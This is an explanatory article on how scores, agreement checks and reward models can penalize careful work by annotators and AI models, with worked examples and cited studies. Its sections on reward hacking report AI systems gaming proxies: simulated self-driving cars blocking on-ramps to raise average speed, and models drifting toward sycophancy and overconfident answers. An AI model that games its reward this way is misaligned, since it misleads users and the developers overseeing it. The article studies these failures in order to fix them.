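# Oversight signals that penalize the careful behavior they are meant to reward

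## What does it mean for an oversight signal to penalize careful behavior?

An oversight signal is any score, rating, flag or test result that someone uses to judge, pay, train or select a worker or an AI model. Examples include a call center's average handling time, an exam mark, a customer's star rating and an alarm from a program that monitors an AI system for misconduct. People rely on such signals because they cannot inspect all the work themselves. Each signal stands in for a target behavior that its designer hopes to encourage, such as accuracy, honesty or thoroughness.

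An oversight signal is inverted when more of the behavior it is meant to reward brings a lower score, at least among those who are already trying to do the work well. This is worse than the ordinary mismatch between any signal and its target, which often only leaves some good work unrewarded. A worker who learns from an inverted score learns to take less care, and a firm that uses it to decide promotions promotes the wrong people. Developers who train an AI model on it get a less careful model.

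### Graders, reward models and human feedback

A grader is a person, program or AI model that scores a piece of work. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text and are then trained further, with graders deciding what counts as a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made this standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the technique into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer numerically. Third, they have the language model write many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring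 answers more likely.

The reward model saves human labor. In an early application, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used at most 60,000 human comparisons, while the language model produced two million texts that needed scores.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

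P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the person picks the higher-scoring answer. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded human choices most probable, so everything the reward model learns about quality in this step comes from those choices. If people pick the less careful of two kinds of answer 70% of the time, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, in favor of the less careful kind. The final step then pushes the language model toward less careful answers, even though the reward model predicts its raters' choices correctly.

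Where a program can check answers, as in mathematics and much of coding, developers often use the program as the grader instead. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers also use AI models as graders, with written instructions about what to look for.

One kind of careful behavior is calibration, which means matching stated confidence to how often the statements turn out to be true. For example, a calibrated forecaster is right about 70% of the time when making claims with 70% confidence.

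### Inversion by correlation and by cause

Both definitions of inversion concern diligent actors, meaning people or models that are trying to do the task well rather than guessing or cheating. A signal shows an inversion by correlation if diligent actors who show more of the target behavior tend to score lower. It shows an inversion by cause if doing the same work more carefully lowers its score. An experimenter can test for an inversion by cause by scoring a matched pair, which is two versions of one piece of work that differ only in the careful behavior.

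A hypothetical example shows why the restriction to diligent actors matters. A firm pays people to answer yes-or-no questions about texts. It does not know the right answers, so it scores each rater by how often they agree with the majority, which is right on 80 of 100 items. Forty percent of the raters guess, 40% do ordinary honest work, and 20% are very careful.

| Raters | Share of pool | Correct on the 80 items the majority gets right | Correct on the 20 items the majority gets wrong | Accuracy | Agreement with majority |
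|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 40% | 40 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Ordinary | 40% | 75 | 5 | 80% | 90% |
| Very careful | 20% | 77.5 | 17.5 | 95% | 80% |

A rater's agreement with the majority is the number of items they get right where the majority is right, plus the number they get wrong where the majority is wrong. Ordinary raters score 75 + 15 = 90, and very careful raters score 77.5 + 2.5 = 80.

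An analyst who looked only at the whole pool would recommend the score without reservation, because agreement correlates strongly with accuracy. Weighted by group size, average agreement is 72 and average accuracy is 71. Their variances are 336 and 324 and their covariance is 288, so the correlation is 288/√(336 × 324), or about +0.87.

Once the guessers are excluded, higher accuracy goes with lower agreement: the very careful group is 15 points more accurate than the ordinary group but agrees with the majority 10 points less. A rater who made no mistakes would agree with the majority on exactly 80 items, ten fewer than an ordinary rater. The damage depends on what the firm does with the score. If it dismisses everyone below 70% agreement, it loses only the guessers, and average accuracy rises from 71% to 85%. If it then keeps only raters above 85% agreement, it also loses the very careful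 ones, and average accuracy falls to 80%.

In this example the two definitions agree. An ordinary rater who started working like a very careful one would gain 2.5 matches where the majority is right and lose 12.5 where it is wrong. But the definitions can disagree in either direction. If a manager gives the most ambiguous items to the most careful raters, their scores will be low because of the items, and accuracy and score will correlate negatively even if extra care on any given item would raise the score. (Selection of who ends up in the records can produce the same pattern.) Conversely, if experienced raters are both faster and more accurate than new ones, a speed score will correlate positively with accuracy, even though every rater who stops to check an answer lowers their own score.

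An Education Next article on the economics of incentives describes a hypothetical case of this last kind, in which a testing program leads every school to use three weeks for test preparation. Because every school does this, differences in scores still closely track differences in real achievement, but three weeks of class time go to activities that build few lasting skills. A school that returned those weeks to ordinary teaching would presumably score lower, which is an inversion by cause despite a high positive correlation.

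Which definition matters more depends on how the signal is used. Pay and training work by changing behavior, so the definition that matters for them is whether taking more care lowers the score. Hiring, dismissal and data filtering select among people or answers that already exist, so a correlation between care and low scores is enough to do harm. A manager who dismisses low scorers loses the careful raters who were given ambiguous items, even if the items, rather than the care, lowered their scores.

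### Five causes

Inversions arise in at least five ways, and a single signal can suffer from several.

1. Care costs time or length, and the signal charges for it. A rater who opens the cited source before judging a claim finishes fewer claims per hour.
2. The signal counts problems that someone found or disclosed. A hospital ward whose nurses log every medication slip has a worse record on paper than a ward whose nurses log only injuries.
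3. The grader knows less than the one graded. A correct diagnosis of a rare disease looks like a blunder to a reviewer who has never met the disease.
4. The scoring formula makes honesty a losing report. If forecasters earn points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened, one who believes 70% expects 0.58 points for saying so and 0.70 for claiming certainty.
5. A signal that separates careless from diligent actors later serves to rank the diligent. The agreement score is good at finding guessers and bad at choosing between the other two groups.

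A grader who "knows less" may just have less time. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, using paid labelers' choices as the signal. The labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source, copied word for word, to summaries written by people in 97% of comparisons on the posts and 89% on the news. The researchers' explanation is that copying is easy to check for, so labelers who mainly check for it can work quickly.

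The labelers had some reason to favor copying, though, because copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers themselves checked 30 summaries from each dataset, their heavily copying model was accurate on 26 and 29. A model that had learned from the human-written summaries and paraphrased more was accurate on 8 and 19. The researchers did not include the human-written summaries, so the check doesn't show how much good work the labelers turned down. Ziegler and colleagues still concluded that the labelers were judging a different quality from the one the researchers wanted.

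### From unrewarded care to penalized care

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of Steven Kerr's classic 1975 article, collects cases of misdirected rewards from politics, medicine, universities and business. In one case, an insurance company wanted its claims division to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they received too little but mostly kept quiet when they received too much. The doctor's statement often did not make clear which of two operations had taken place, but writing to ask would have lowered another score, the share of claims paid within two days, so new clerks soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

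The careful act here, asking the doctor, carried a penalty. Frankness also carries one in Kerr's example from politics, where voters withhold support from candidates who explain where the money will come from. In many of his other cases, good behavior just earns little. University teaching, for example, brings few rewards compared with research. Skaggs, Manz and colleagues (2018), in *On the folly of punishing A while hoping for A*, gave the punishment of good behavior its own name and called it potentially even more extreme than the fault Kerr described.

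Kerr's evidence is mostly anecdote. His most striking numbers come from Broward County, Florida, where court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of 598 proceedings in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. These figures are suggestive, but we can't determine the effect of the higher fee without knowing how many of the 598 people really were incapacitated.

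Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward that looks foolish for one goal may serve the other. Kerr partly concedes this by listing hypocrisy among the causes, since some rewarders get exactly what they privately want. Similarly, a speed score that lowers accuracy is inverted with respect to accuracy, but a firm that needs answers by noon may knowingly accept the trade. The inversion becomes a fault when the firm believes it is rewarding accuracy.

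The standard explanation of how failing to reward care turns into penalizing it comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled an employer and a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer observes noisy measures of some of this effort and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measure. The worker chooses the efforts that maximize pay after subtracting the cost of effort and an allowance for risk. In the main version of the model, that cost depends only on total effort, so a higher rate for one task leads the worker to give the others less attention.

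An oversight signal that doesn't measure care still penalizes it when care and measured output compete for the same hours. Suppose a worker makes ten pieces an hour and earns a fee for each, and nobody measures quality. Quality formally has a weight of zero in the worker's pay, but an hour spent checking pieces loses the worker the fee for ten, so its effective weight is negative.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures of output exist. The case for paying by results on measured tasks weakens as the worker's other tasks become harder to measure. Their main example was the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared this would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Under the model, it can also help to split jobs, so that one person does the easily measured work under strong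 incentives and another does the rest.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied this model to AI training. Each quality of an answer has a true value w to the developer and, if the grader measures it, a reward weight r. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the grader, rather than the developer's real goals, drives the AI's behavior. The AI then acts as if a measured quality were worth λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one (1 − λ)w. Dividing these values by w gives what Wang and Huang call the distortion index. If λ is 0.5 and the grader weights user satisfaction at twice its true value, the index is 1.5 for satisfaction and 0.5 for any unmeasured quality. They use this to explain sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they like to hear. In their account, the reward model overweights satisfaction if raters struggle to tell "correct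 but uncomfortable" from "incorrect but pleasing".

The index is useful for ranking which qualities a model will neglect most, and developers can in principle compute it before release. Wang and Huang also claim that a measured quality gets too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1, but this cannot be right in general. If total effort is fixed and there are just two equally valuable qualities, with indices of 0.95 and 0.5, the one at 0.95 gets more than its proper half. Their model also assumes that every measured quality has a positive reward weight, so it covers care that the grader overlooks but not care that the grader notices and penalizes.

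*Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) does allow for negative weights. It follows the economist George Baker in measuring distortion as the angle between two vectors, one listing the effect of each kind of effort on the employer's goal and the other listing its effect on the score. Suppose a unit of each of two kinds of effort adds 3 and 1 to the goal, and changes the score by +3 and −1. The cosine of the angle is 0.8, which suggests decent alignment, even though every unit of the second kind of effort lowers the score. A good overall figure can hide an inversion, just as the correlation of +0.87 did among the raters.

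### Goodhart's law and correlated proxies

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version, which Lambert also cites, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarize.

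- Regressional: the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so choosing by the measure partly means choosing the discrepancy. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone runs into this.
- Extremal: strong optimization leads outside the range in which the correlation held.
- Causal: the measure does not bring about the goal, so raising it may leave the goal where it was.
- Adversarial: other people game the measure.

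El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, that is, on how large the rare, extreme mismatches are.

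Goodhart's law concerns what pressure does to a signal, but an inversion can exist without pressure. In the rater example, very careful raters already score below ordinary ones, though nobody has gamed the signal or changed their behavior. Pressure then does harm by pushing raters toward ordinary work or driving careful ones out. Of Goodhart's mechanisms, the extremal one is most like an inversion, because the relation between agreement and accuracy reverses beyond a certain level of accuracy. But the extreme in the textbook cases is a strange region that nobody had in mind, while here it is very good work.

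*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes that a reward counts as a proxy for the true reward if the two correlate positively over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy, meaning some ordinary, pre-existing way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for the proxy ends up with lower true reward than the base policy had.

In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers, and the goal is to reduce total commuting time. Under normal driving, average speed correlates well with short commutes, so it qualifies as a proxy. When the researchers trained the cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited. The true reward, the negative of total commuting time, fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380.

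This definition does not count the rater example as reward hacking, whichever raters form the base. If the base is the whole pool, agreement is a proxy (r = 0.87), but a firm that optimizes for it ends up with ordinary raters at 80% accuracy, which is above the pool's 71%. If the base is only the diligent raters, who average 85%, optimizing for agreement lowers accuracy to 80%, but agreement is not a proxy because the correlation in this group is negative. Whether agreement qualifies as a proxy therefore depends on which raters the analyst includes, and in neither case does the definition identify a problem concerning the raters at 95%.

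This also limits Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy, which penalizes a system for drifting from the base policy. It worked well in their experiments, where the base policy almost never produced the harmful behavior. An inversion occurs within the base policy's ordinary behavior, so staying close to that policy does not remove it.

### Noise, cheating and sign errors

Three other faults can look like an inversion and call for different repairs.

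Noise is the most common flaw in an oversight signal. People disagree about quality even when they all try hard. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. If raters would otherwise always pick the better of two answers, and a fifth of their choices flip at random, the better answer still wins 80% of the time, so more ratings reveal the right order. In an inversion, the worse answer wins more than half the time on some class of work, and more ratings only make the wrong order more certain. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flipped choice separately for each comparison, with response length as one of the inputs because longer answers are more tiring to read. If that chance exceeded one half for long, thorough answers, noise caused by fatigue would become an inversion.

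Cheating raises a score without the work that the score is meant to represent. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed students the answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. Her cheating is no evidence that the tests ranked honest students wrongly. Better security fixes this kind of problem, but it doesn't help the very careful rater, who would still score 80% after every cheat and guesser had left.

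A sign error is a bug that reverses the whole signal. Ziegler and colleagues reported one from their own training runs, where a code change flipped the sign of a reward meant to favor text with positive sentiment. That would normally have driven the model into gibberish, but the bug also flipped the penalty for straying from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so under the reversed reward the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

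Laidlaw and colleagues' definition excludes a reward with its sign reversed because such a reward was never a reasonable proxy. A reversed sign ranks the worst work highest, which anyone who reads a few outputs will notice. An inversion among diligent actors still correctly ranks the guessers last. A check for a flipped sign in the raters' scores would have returned +0.87, indicating no reversal.

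## Do speed and agreement scores penalize careful annotators?

Annotators produce the human judgments that developers use to train and test AI systems. They draw boxes around objects in photographs, check the claims in a chatbot's answers, and choose the better of two pages of search results. Many work for contractors such as Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI, and others do small tasks on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Companies mostly buy labels for tasks whose right answers they don't already know, so managers judge annotators largely by how long they take and whether their answers match other people's.

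### Timers, rejections and pay

The usual measure of speed is average handling time, the time a given kind of task should take. Chandhiramowuli reports in *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)* that the AI company and the annotation firm agree on this number at the start of a project. The AI company bargains for a lower number, and the annotation firm tries to resist without damaging the relationship. A manager in India told Chandhiramowuli that the industry standard for drawing boxes around objects was six seconds. Managers also track hourly targets, accuracy rates and productivity scores.

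Even an accurate average completion time can be too short for everyone who does the task properly. Suppose 40% of annotators click through a task in two minutes without reading it, while the other 60% read it and take seven minutes. The average is five minutes, so every annotator who reads the task exceeds it.

Some contractors pay by the hour, but only up to the estimated time for each task. One Telus rater interviewed for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video ran for three hours. A rater who took ten minutes got paid for five. At $14 an hour, the top of the range another Telus rater reported, that works out to $7 per hour worked. On some other projects, the task expires when the maximum time runs out, and the annotator earns nothing for it.

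Mechanical Turk pays per item. The requester, who posts the task, can reject a worker's result, in which case the worker loses the fee and their approval rate falls. Requesters often admit only workers with very high approval rates. If the threshold is 99%, a newcomer with 100 completed tasks falls below it after two rejections. Requesters also set minimum times and reject work submitted suspiciously fast.

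A cap on paid time almost by definition directly penalizes careful checking, since annotators lose money or standing when a check runs past the limit. Evidence is needed on how often such limits are too short and how much they reduce accuracy.

### What annotators report

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet average estimated times, and over half of those said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping protects the worker's record, but it presumably leaves the hardest tasks to people willing to rush them.

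One contractor on Google projects called the time estimate "the almighty driver", and another recalled a manager warning raters that they would lose their jobs unless their times came down. 86% of respondents also found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear.

These percentages come from 160 people who answered an appeal on social media and in workers' networks, and those with complaints had the most reason to answer. The union also has an interest in the result. Nobody checked the respondents' labels, so the survey is evidence that many annotators feel they have too little time to work accurately, but weaker evidence of how accurate they are.

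Google's raters had made similar complaints earlier. In *I'm paid $14 an hour to rate AI-generated Google search results*, Allen (2024), a search rater and union officer, wrote that the timer allowed less time than the job required. According to Allen, Google set both the time limits and the ratings that raters had to match, although contracting companies employed them. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relayed Bloomberg's interviews with contract workers who reviewed answers from Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, very quickly for as little as $14 an hour.

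Workers on Mechanical Turk reported more mixed experiences. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, collected 207 responses there and dropped 59 as spam or incomplete. Respondents generally found timers and time estimates well calibrated. But minimum times worked badly, because they made the recorded time longer without making workers more careful. When a task required a minimum time, 41.5% said they filled the extra time with other things. One worker on Reddit described finishing a survey, making lunch and then submitting it.

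A further 22.4% said that a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. A careless worker might say the same, so we cannot tell from this figure how many good answers the filters threw away. It still deserves some weight because Huang and colleagues admitted only people who had completed at least 100 tasks and had at least 97% of their work approved.

Requesters have reason to want filters, since more than a quarter of the responses to the same survey were unusable even with that entry requirement. Huang and colleagues still advise against rejecting work for its speed unless the speed is humanly impossible. They suggest screening workers with paid qualification tasks before the main job and explaining every rejection.

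### Does slower work mean better work?

Very fast work does tend to be worse. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015) analyzed about 23,000 judgments by 99 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India on whether a web link matched a name in a news article. Judgments that took under 80 seconds were less accurate, and so were very slow ones, above 1,500 seconds in the American group and 600 in the Indian group. But the recorded time ran from when a worker accepted a task until they submitted it, so some of the slowest workers may have been doing something else.

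Individual items did not follow the overall pattern. Venanzi and colleagues examined 13 items with more than ten judgments each. Longer times went with significantly better answers on three of them and significantly worse answers on two, and the other eight showed no clear relation. A worker may need to open the page to judge "Southern Avenue", which is ambiguous, but can match "Switzerland" to its link at a glance. Among the Indian workers, the best judgments on "Switzerland" took between 5 and 20 seconds, so a filter that rejected everything under 80 seconds would have thrown them out.

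Venanzi and colleagues address this problem with a statistical model that estimates a separate time window for each item and how likely each worker is to make an honest attempt. It classified items up to 11% more accurately than competing methods. However, the model assumes that every honest attempt falls inside the window, so it treats an annotator who keeps checking long after everyone else has stopped like a spammer.

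Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *SLVMEval*, combined speed with other evidence. They needed people to confirm that deliberately damaged videos, some nearly three hours long, looked worse than the originals. They flagged workers who were consistently among the fastest 10%, who repeatedly contradicted a near-unanimous group, or who scored 20% or less on tasks where most people managed about 80%. They reviewed by hand those who showed several of these signs, and excluded 227 workers in total. The combination matters because someone is always in the fastest 10%, even if everybody is careful.

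They also found a way to discourage skipping that did not rely on timing workers. The answer buttons stayed inactive until the worker had moved to the damaged part of the video and confirmed checking it. Workers could still click without looking, but those who were quick and attentive were not penalized for their speed.

The best evidence on the effect of time limits themselves is an experiment in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2025), in which 30 workers identified the breed of dog in 250 photographs. Three equal groups saw each photograph for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, and workers could then take as long as they liked to answer. The researchers also combined the answers of three workers at a time and kept only the images on which enough of them agreed.

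| Viewing time | Average accuracy | Accuracy when the dog was small in the frame | Images kept after combining three workers | Accuracy on the images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 88% | 69% | 161 of 250 | 99.6% |
| 1 second | 98% | 95% | 212 of 250 | 99.95% |
| 2.5 seconds | 96% | 88% | 203 of 250 | 100% |

A severe time limit clearly hurt accuracy, while one second was apparently enough. The dip in accuracy at 2.5 seconds may reflect boredom, since workers could not answer early and four complained about the wait. It may also be chance, since each group had only ten people.

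Lim and colleagues conclude that combining answers preserves quality under a time limit. The labels it kept were almost perfect, but the procedure set aside 36% of the images at 0.1 seconds, compared with 15% at one second. A dataset builder loses little by sending those images back for a longer look, but dropping them leaves the dataset short of hard cases.

Lim and colleagues also examined an older dataset in which 2,571 people labeled simpler images without a time limit. On average, 2,425 of them took longer over their wrong answers than their right ones, and only 118 took longer over their right ones. The researchers suggest that cutting off the extra time would therefore do little harm. This inference is weak, because hard images cause both slowness and mistakes, and the extra seconds may have prevented further errors.

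Recognizing a dog also takes far less time than checking a chatbot's claims, and no one in the experiment lost money by being slow, as workers do in a contest. In *Beyond monetary incentives*, Feyisetan and Simperl (2019) had groups of 100 workers compete for about six minutes to mark the names of people, places and organizations in tweets. Only the top one, five or ten earned anything. The ranking took some account of quality, giving five times as many points for a tweet when a worker correctly marked the number of names in an answer key. Workers spent about 4.7 seconds per name, compared with 9.7 in an earlier study that had no time limit and paid everyone who completed the task. They also missed more names and marked more wrong ones. The contests changed both the time pressure and the chance of getting paid, so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy the time pressure caused.

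All this evidence is about labels only. None of these researchers trained one model on hurried labels and another on unhurried ones, so AWU-CWA and TechEquity's claim that poor control over the work leads to riskier AI systems is still an inference, though a plausible one, particularly for tasks like fact-checking.

### How much would an error have to cost?

Pay per item encourages speed even without a timer. If a firm pays $2 per item, a careful rater who does 5 items an hour at 95% accuracy earns $10 an hour, while a fast one who does 12 at 75% accuracy earns $24.

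Suppose the firm audits 10% of the items, with an auditor who never makes mistakes. The careful rater makes 0.25 errors an hour, and the auditor finds 0.025 of them on average. The fast rater makes 3 an hour, and the auditor finds 0.3. Before any fines, the fast rater earns $14 more an hour. Since the auditor finds 0.275 more of the fast rater's errors per hour, the two earn the same only if the fine for each error found is $14/0.275, or about $51.

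| Pay scheme | Careful rater, per hour | Fast rater, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2 per item, no audit | $10.00 | $24.00 |
| $2 per item, 10% audited, no fee for errors found | $9.95 | $23.40 |
| $2 per item, all audited, no fee for errors found | $9.50 | $18.00 |
| $2 per item, 10% audited, $51 deducted per error found | $8.73 | $8.70 |
| $15 per hour | $15.00 | $15.00 |

Withholding the fee for bad work, as Mechanical Turk requesters do, does little to reduce the fast rater's advantage. Even if the firm checked every item, the fast rater would earn almost twice as much as the careful one, because the fast rater gets 9 of 12 items right each hour and the careful rater gets 4.75 of 5. For the careful rater to earn more, the firm has to charge far more for an error than it pays for an item.

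Few workers would accept an explicit $51 fine on a $2 task. The careful rater would incur one about every 40 hours and lose five hours' earnings each time. But a suspension can cost a worker that much, since $51 is only about two hours of the fast rater's income. Of AWU-CWA and TechEquity's respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those went unpaid while suspended. A penalty encourages care only if workers know what triggers it, however. One former Outlier worker lost access to the platform for three months after a notice about unspecified violations, until a manager intervened.

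Raising the fee doesn't help either. At $4 an item, the fast rater's lead doubles to $28 an hour. One of Huang and colleagues' respondents said that very high rates make people rush to finish as many items as possible before others take them.

Hourly pay removes the rater's reward for speed, in line with Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for fixed wages when part of the job is hard to measure. It also shifts the incentive for speed to the employer. At $15 an hour, an item costs $3 from the careful rater and $1.25 from the fast one, so a manager who sees only volume has a strong reason to set a target. A target of ten items an hour would penalize the careful rater again, through dismissal instead of lower earnings. An employer who caps paid time at the estimate is in effect paying slower raters per item.

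The cheap labels may cost the firm more than careful ones for the same accuracy. If the items are yes-or-no questions and raters make mistakes independently, the firm needs a majority vote of nine fast raters to match the careful rater's 95%. At the piece rate, those nine ratings cost $18 per item, compared with $2 for one careful rating. At the hourly rate, they cost $11.25, compared with $3.

### When the dissenting annotator is right

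Nine votes are no better than one if everyone makes the same mistake, and an agreement score then marks down whoever got it right.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity spoke with a former Outlier worker and business expert who lost marks when a non-expert reviewed their work, and then had to appeal. Managers often avoided a proper appeal by telling workers to raise their averages with more good work. A policy change at Google may have made such cases more common. The company had encouraged raters to skip specialized answers from its Gemini models if they lacked "critical expertise", but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate whatever parts they understood. If a contractor scores raters by agreement, having more non-specialists in the pool means more votes against the specialist. Nobody in this literature has counted how often experts lose marks for correct answers.

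Dataset builders usually report agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance. The best-known one for two annotators is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of items on which they agree and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

The correction fixes one kind of case in which raw agreement ranks a careless annotator above a careful one. Suppose 5 of 100 chatbot answers contain a dangerous error, and the reference marks exactly those five. An annotator who clicks "no problem" every time agrees with the reference on 95 items. One who reads everything, catches all five errors and wrongly flags six other answers agrees on 94. The careless annotator's P_e is 0.95, the same as their raw agreement, so their kappa is 0. The careful annotator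 has a P_e of 0.851 and a kappa of about 0.60.

Kappa corrects for lucky matches but not for shared mistakes, so it cannot help when the reference itself is wrong. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, James (2026) advises treating agreement as a context-dependent indicator of reliability, not an absolute measure of quality. Disagreement can also reflect legitimate differences in judgment, so James recommends studying its patterns and points to methods that model individual annotators instead of collapsing their answers into one label. James also cites a review of 591 language datasets that found inconsistent quality control.

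James also describes giving better annotators more weight, but whether this helps depends on how the weights are estimated. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the best weight for an annotator with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). An annotator with 95% accuracy gets 2.94 and can outvote two with 80% accuracy, who get 1.39 each. Suppose the builder instead estimates accuracy from agreement with the majority, which in the first section's example was 80% for the very careful raters and 90% for the ordinary ones. The careful rater's weight drops from 2.94 to 1.39 and the ordinary rater's rises from 1.39 to 2.20, so one ordinary rater can outvote a careful one. More sophisticated methods that infer reliability from the votes, including Venanzi and colleagues' model, can fail in the same way because they also assume that annotators err independently. It is safer to base the weights on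 accuracy on items that specialists have checked separately.

Builders can also treat disagreement as a sign that the item may be at fault. Matsuda and colleagues discarded any pair of videos if at least one of five workers said the attempted damage had failed completely, which removed 1,081 of 4,239 candidates. But that answer could still count against a worker who gave it repeatedly when the others saw clear damage, because they treated this pattern as a warning sign. Their manual review gave observant workers who disagreed some protection.

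Such reviews are more worthwhile once the guessers are gone. In the first section's example, only 34% of the answers that differ from the majority are correct while guessers remain in the pool. After the firm removes them, 69% are correct, so a manager who still marks down every dissenting answer is usually penalizing a correct one.

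## Are hedged answers rated lower than confident ones?

A hedge is wording that marks an answer as uncertain, such as "I think" or "I'm not sure, but". Hedges help readers if they appear mainly on answers that are wrong, because readers then know what to check. A sound grader would therefore rank four versions of an answer in this order, from best to worst: correct and direct, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, wrong and direct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) uses this order as the standard for a reward model capable of the task.

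Suppose hedging costs a correct answer *a* points and gains a wrong answer *b* points. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, hedging changes its expected score by

(1 − p)b − pa.

Under the sound order, *a* and *b* are both positive, and hedging has a higher expected score than answering directly whenever *p* is below *b*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, for example, a model scores best by hedging when it is less than 75% sure and answering directly when it is more than 75% sure.

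If the grader also takes points off hedged wrong answers, *b* is negative, and both terms lower the score at every value of *p*. A model that is 10% sure then scores best by sounding as certain as one that is 99% sure. A test for this fault has to include wrong answers, because even a sound grader marks down hedged correct answers.

### Human raters

Human preference data show a small penalty for hedging. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets of preferred and rejected texts and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked confidence. The differences are statistically significant, but the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

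In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers who could not see these instructions marked factual errors in the answers. The researchers then checked a sample more closely themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers' judgments.

| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
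|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the reverse order. The researchers' sample contained at most about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive answers is much too large to be chance, so crowdworkers evidently missed most of the errors in those answers.

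Raters had little time to find errors. Hosking and colleagues paid them £0.60 to check each pair of answers, and median earnings exceeded £13 an hour, so the typical pair took less than three minutes. The researchers asked them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google and to check for several other kinds of error.

The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The table excludes refusals, but the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hedging.

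Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, came closer to isolating the effect of hedging by adding hedges or expressions of certainty to existing answers. Nine people, in three groups, judged 100 answers against a reference answer. Their verdicts were right 87.3% of the time for both plain and confident answers, and 87.0% for hedged ones. The sample is too small to rule out a difference of a few points, but the results suggest that people judge hedged answers fairly when they can see the right answer. Raters who compare chatbot answers for training usually don't have a reference answer to check against.

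### Reward models

Zhou and colleagues also tested an OpenAssistant reward model trained on the four datasets they searched. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening words of an answer. Plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

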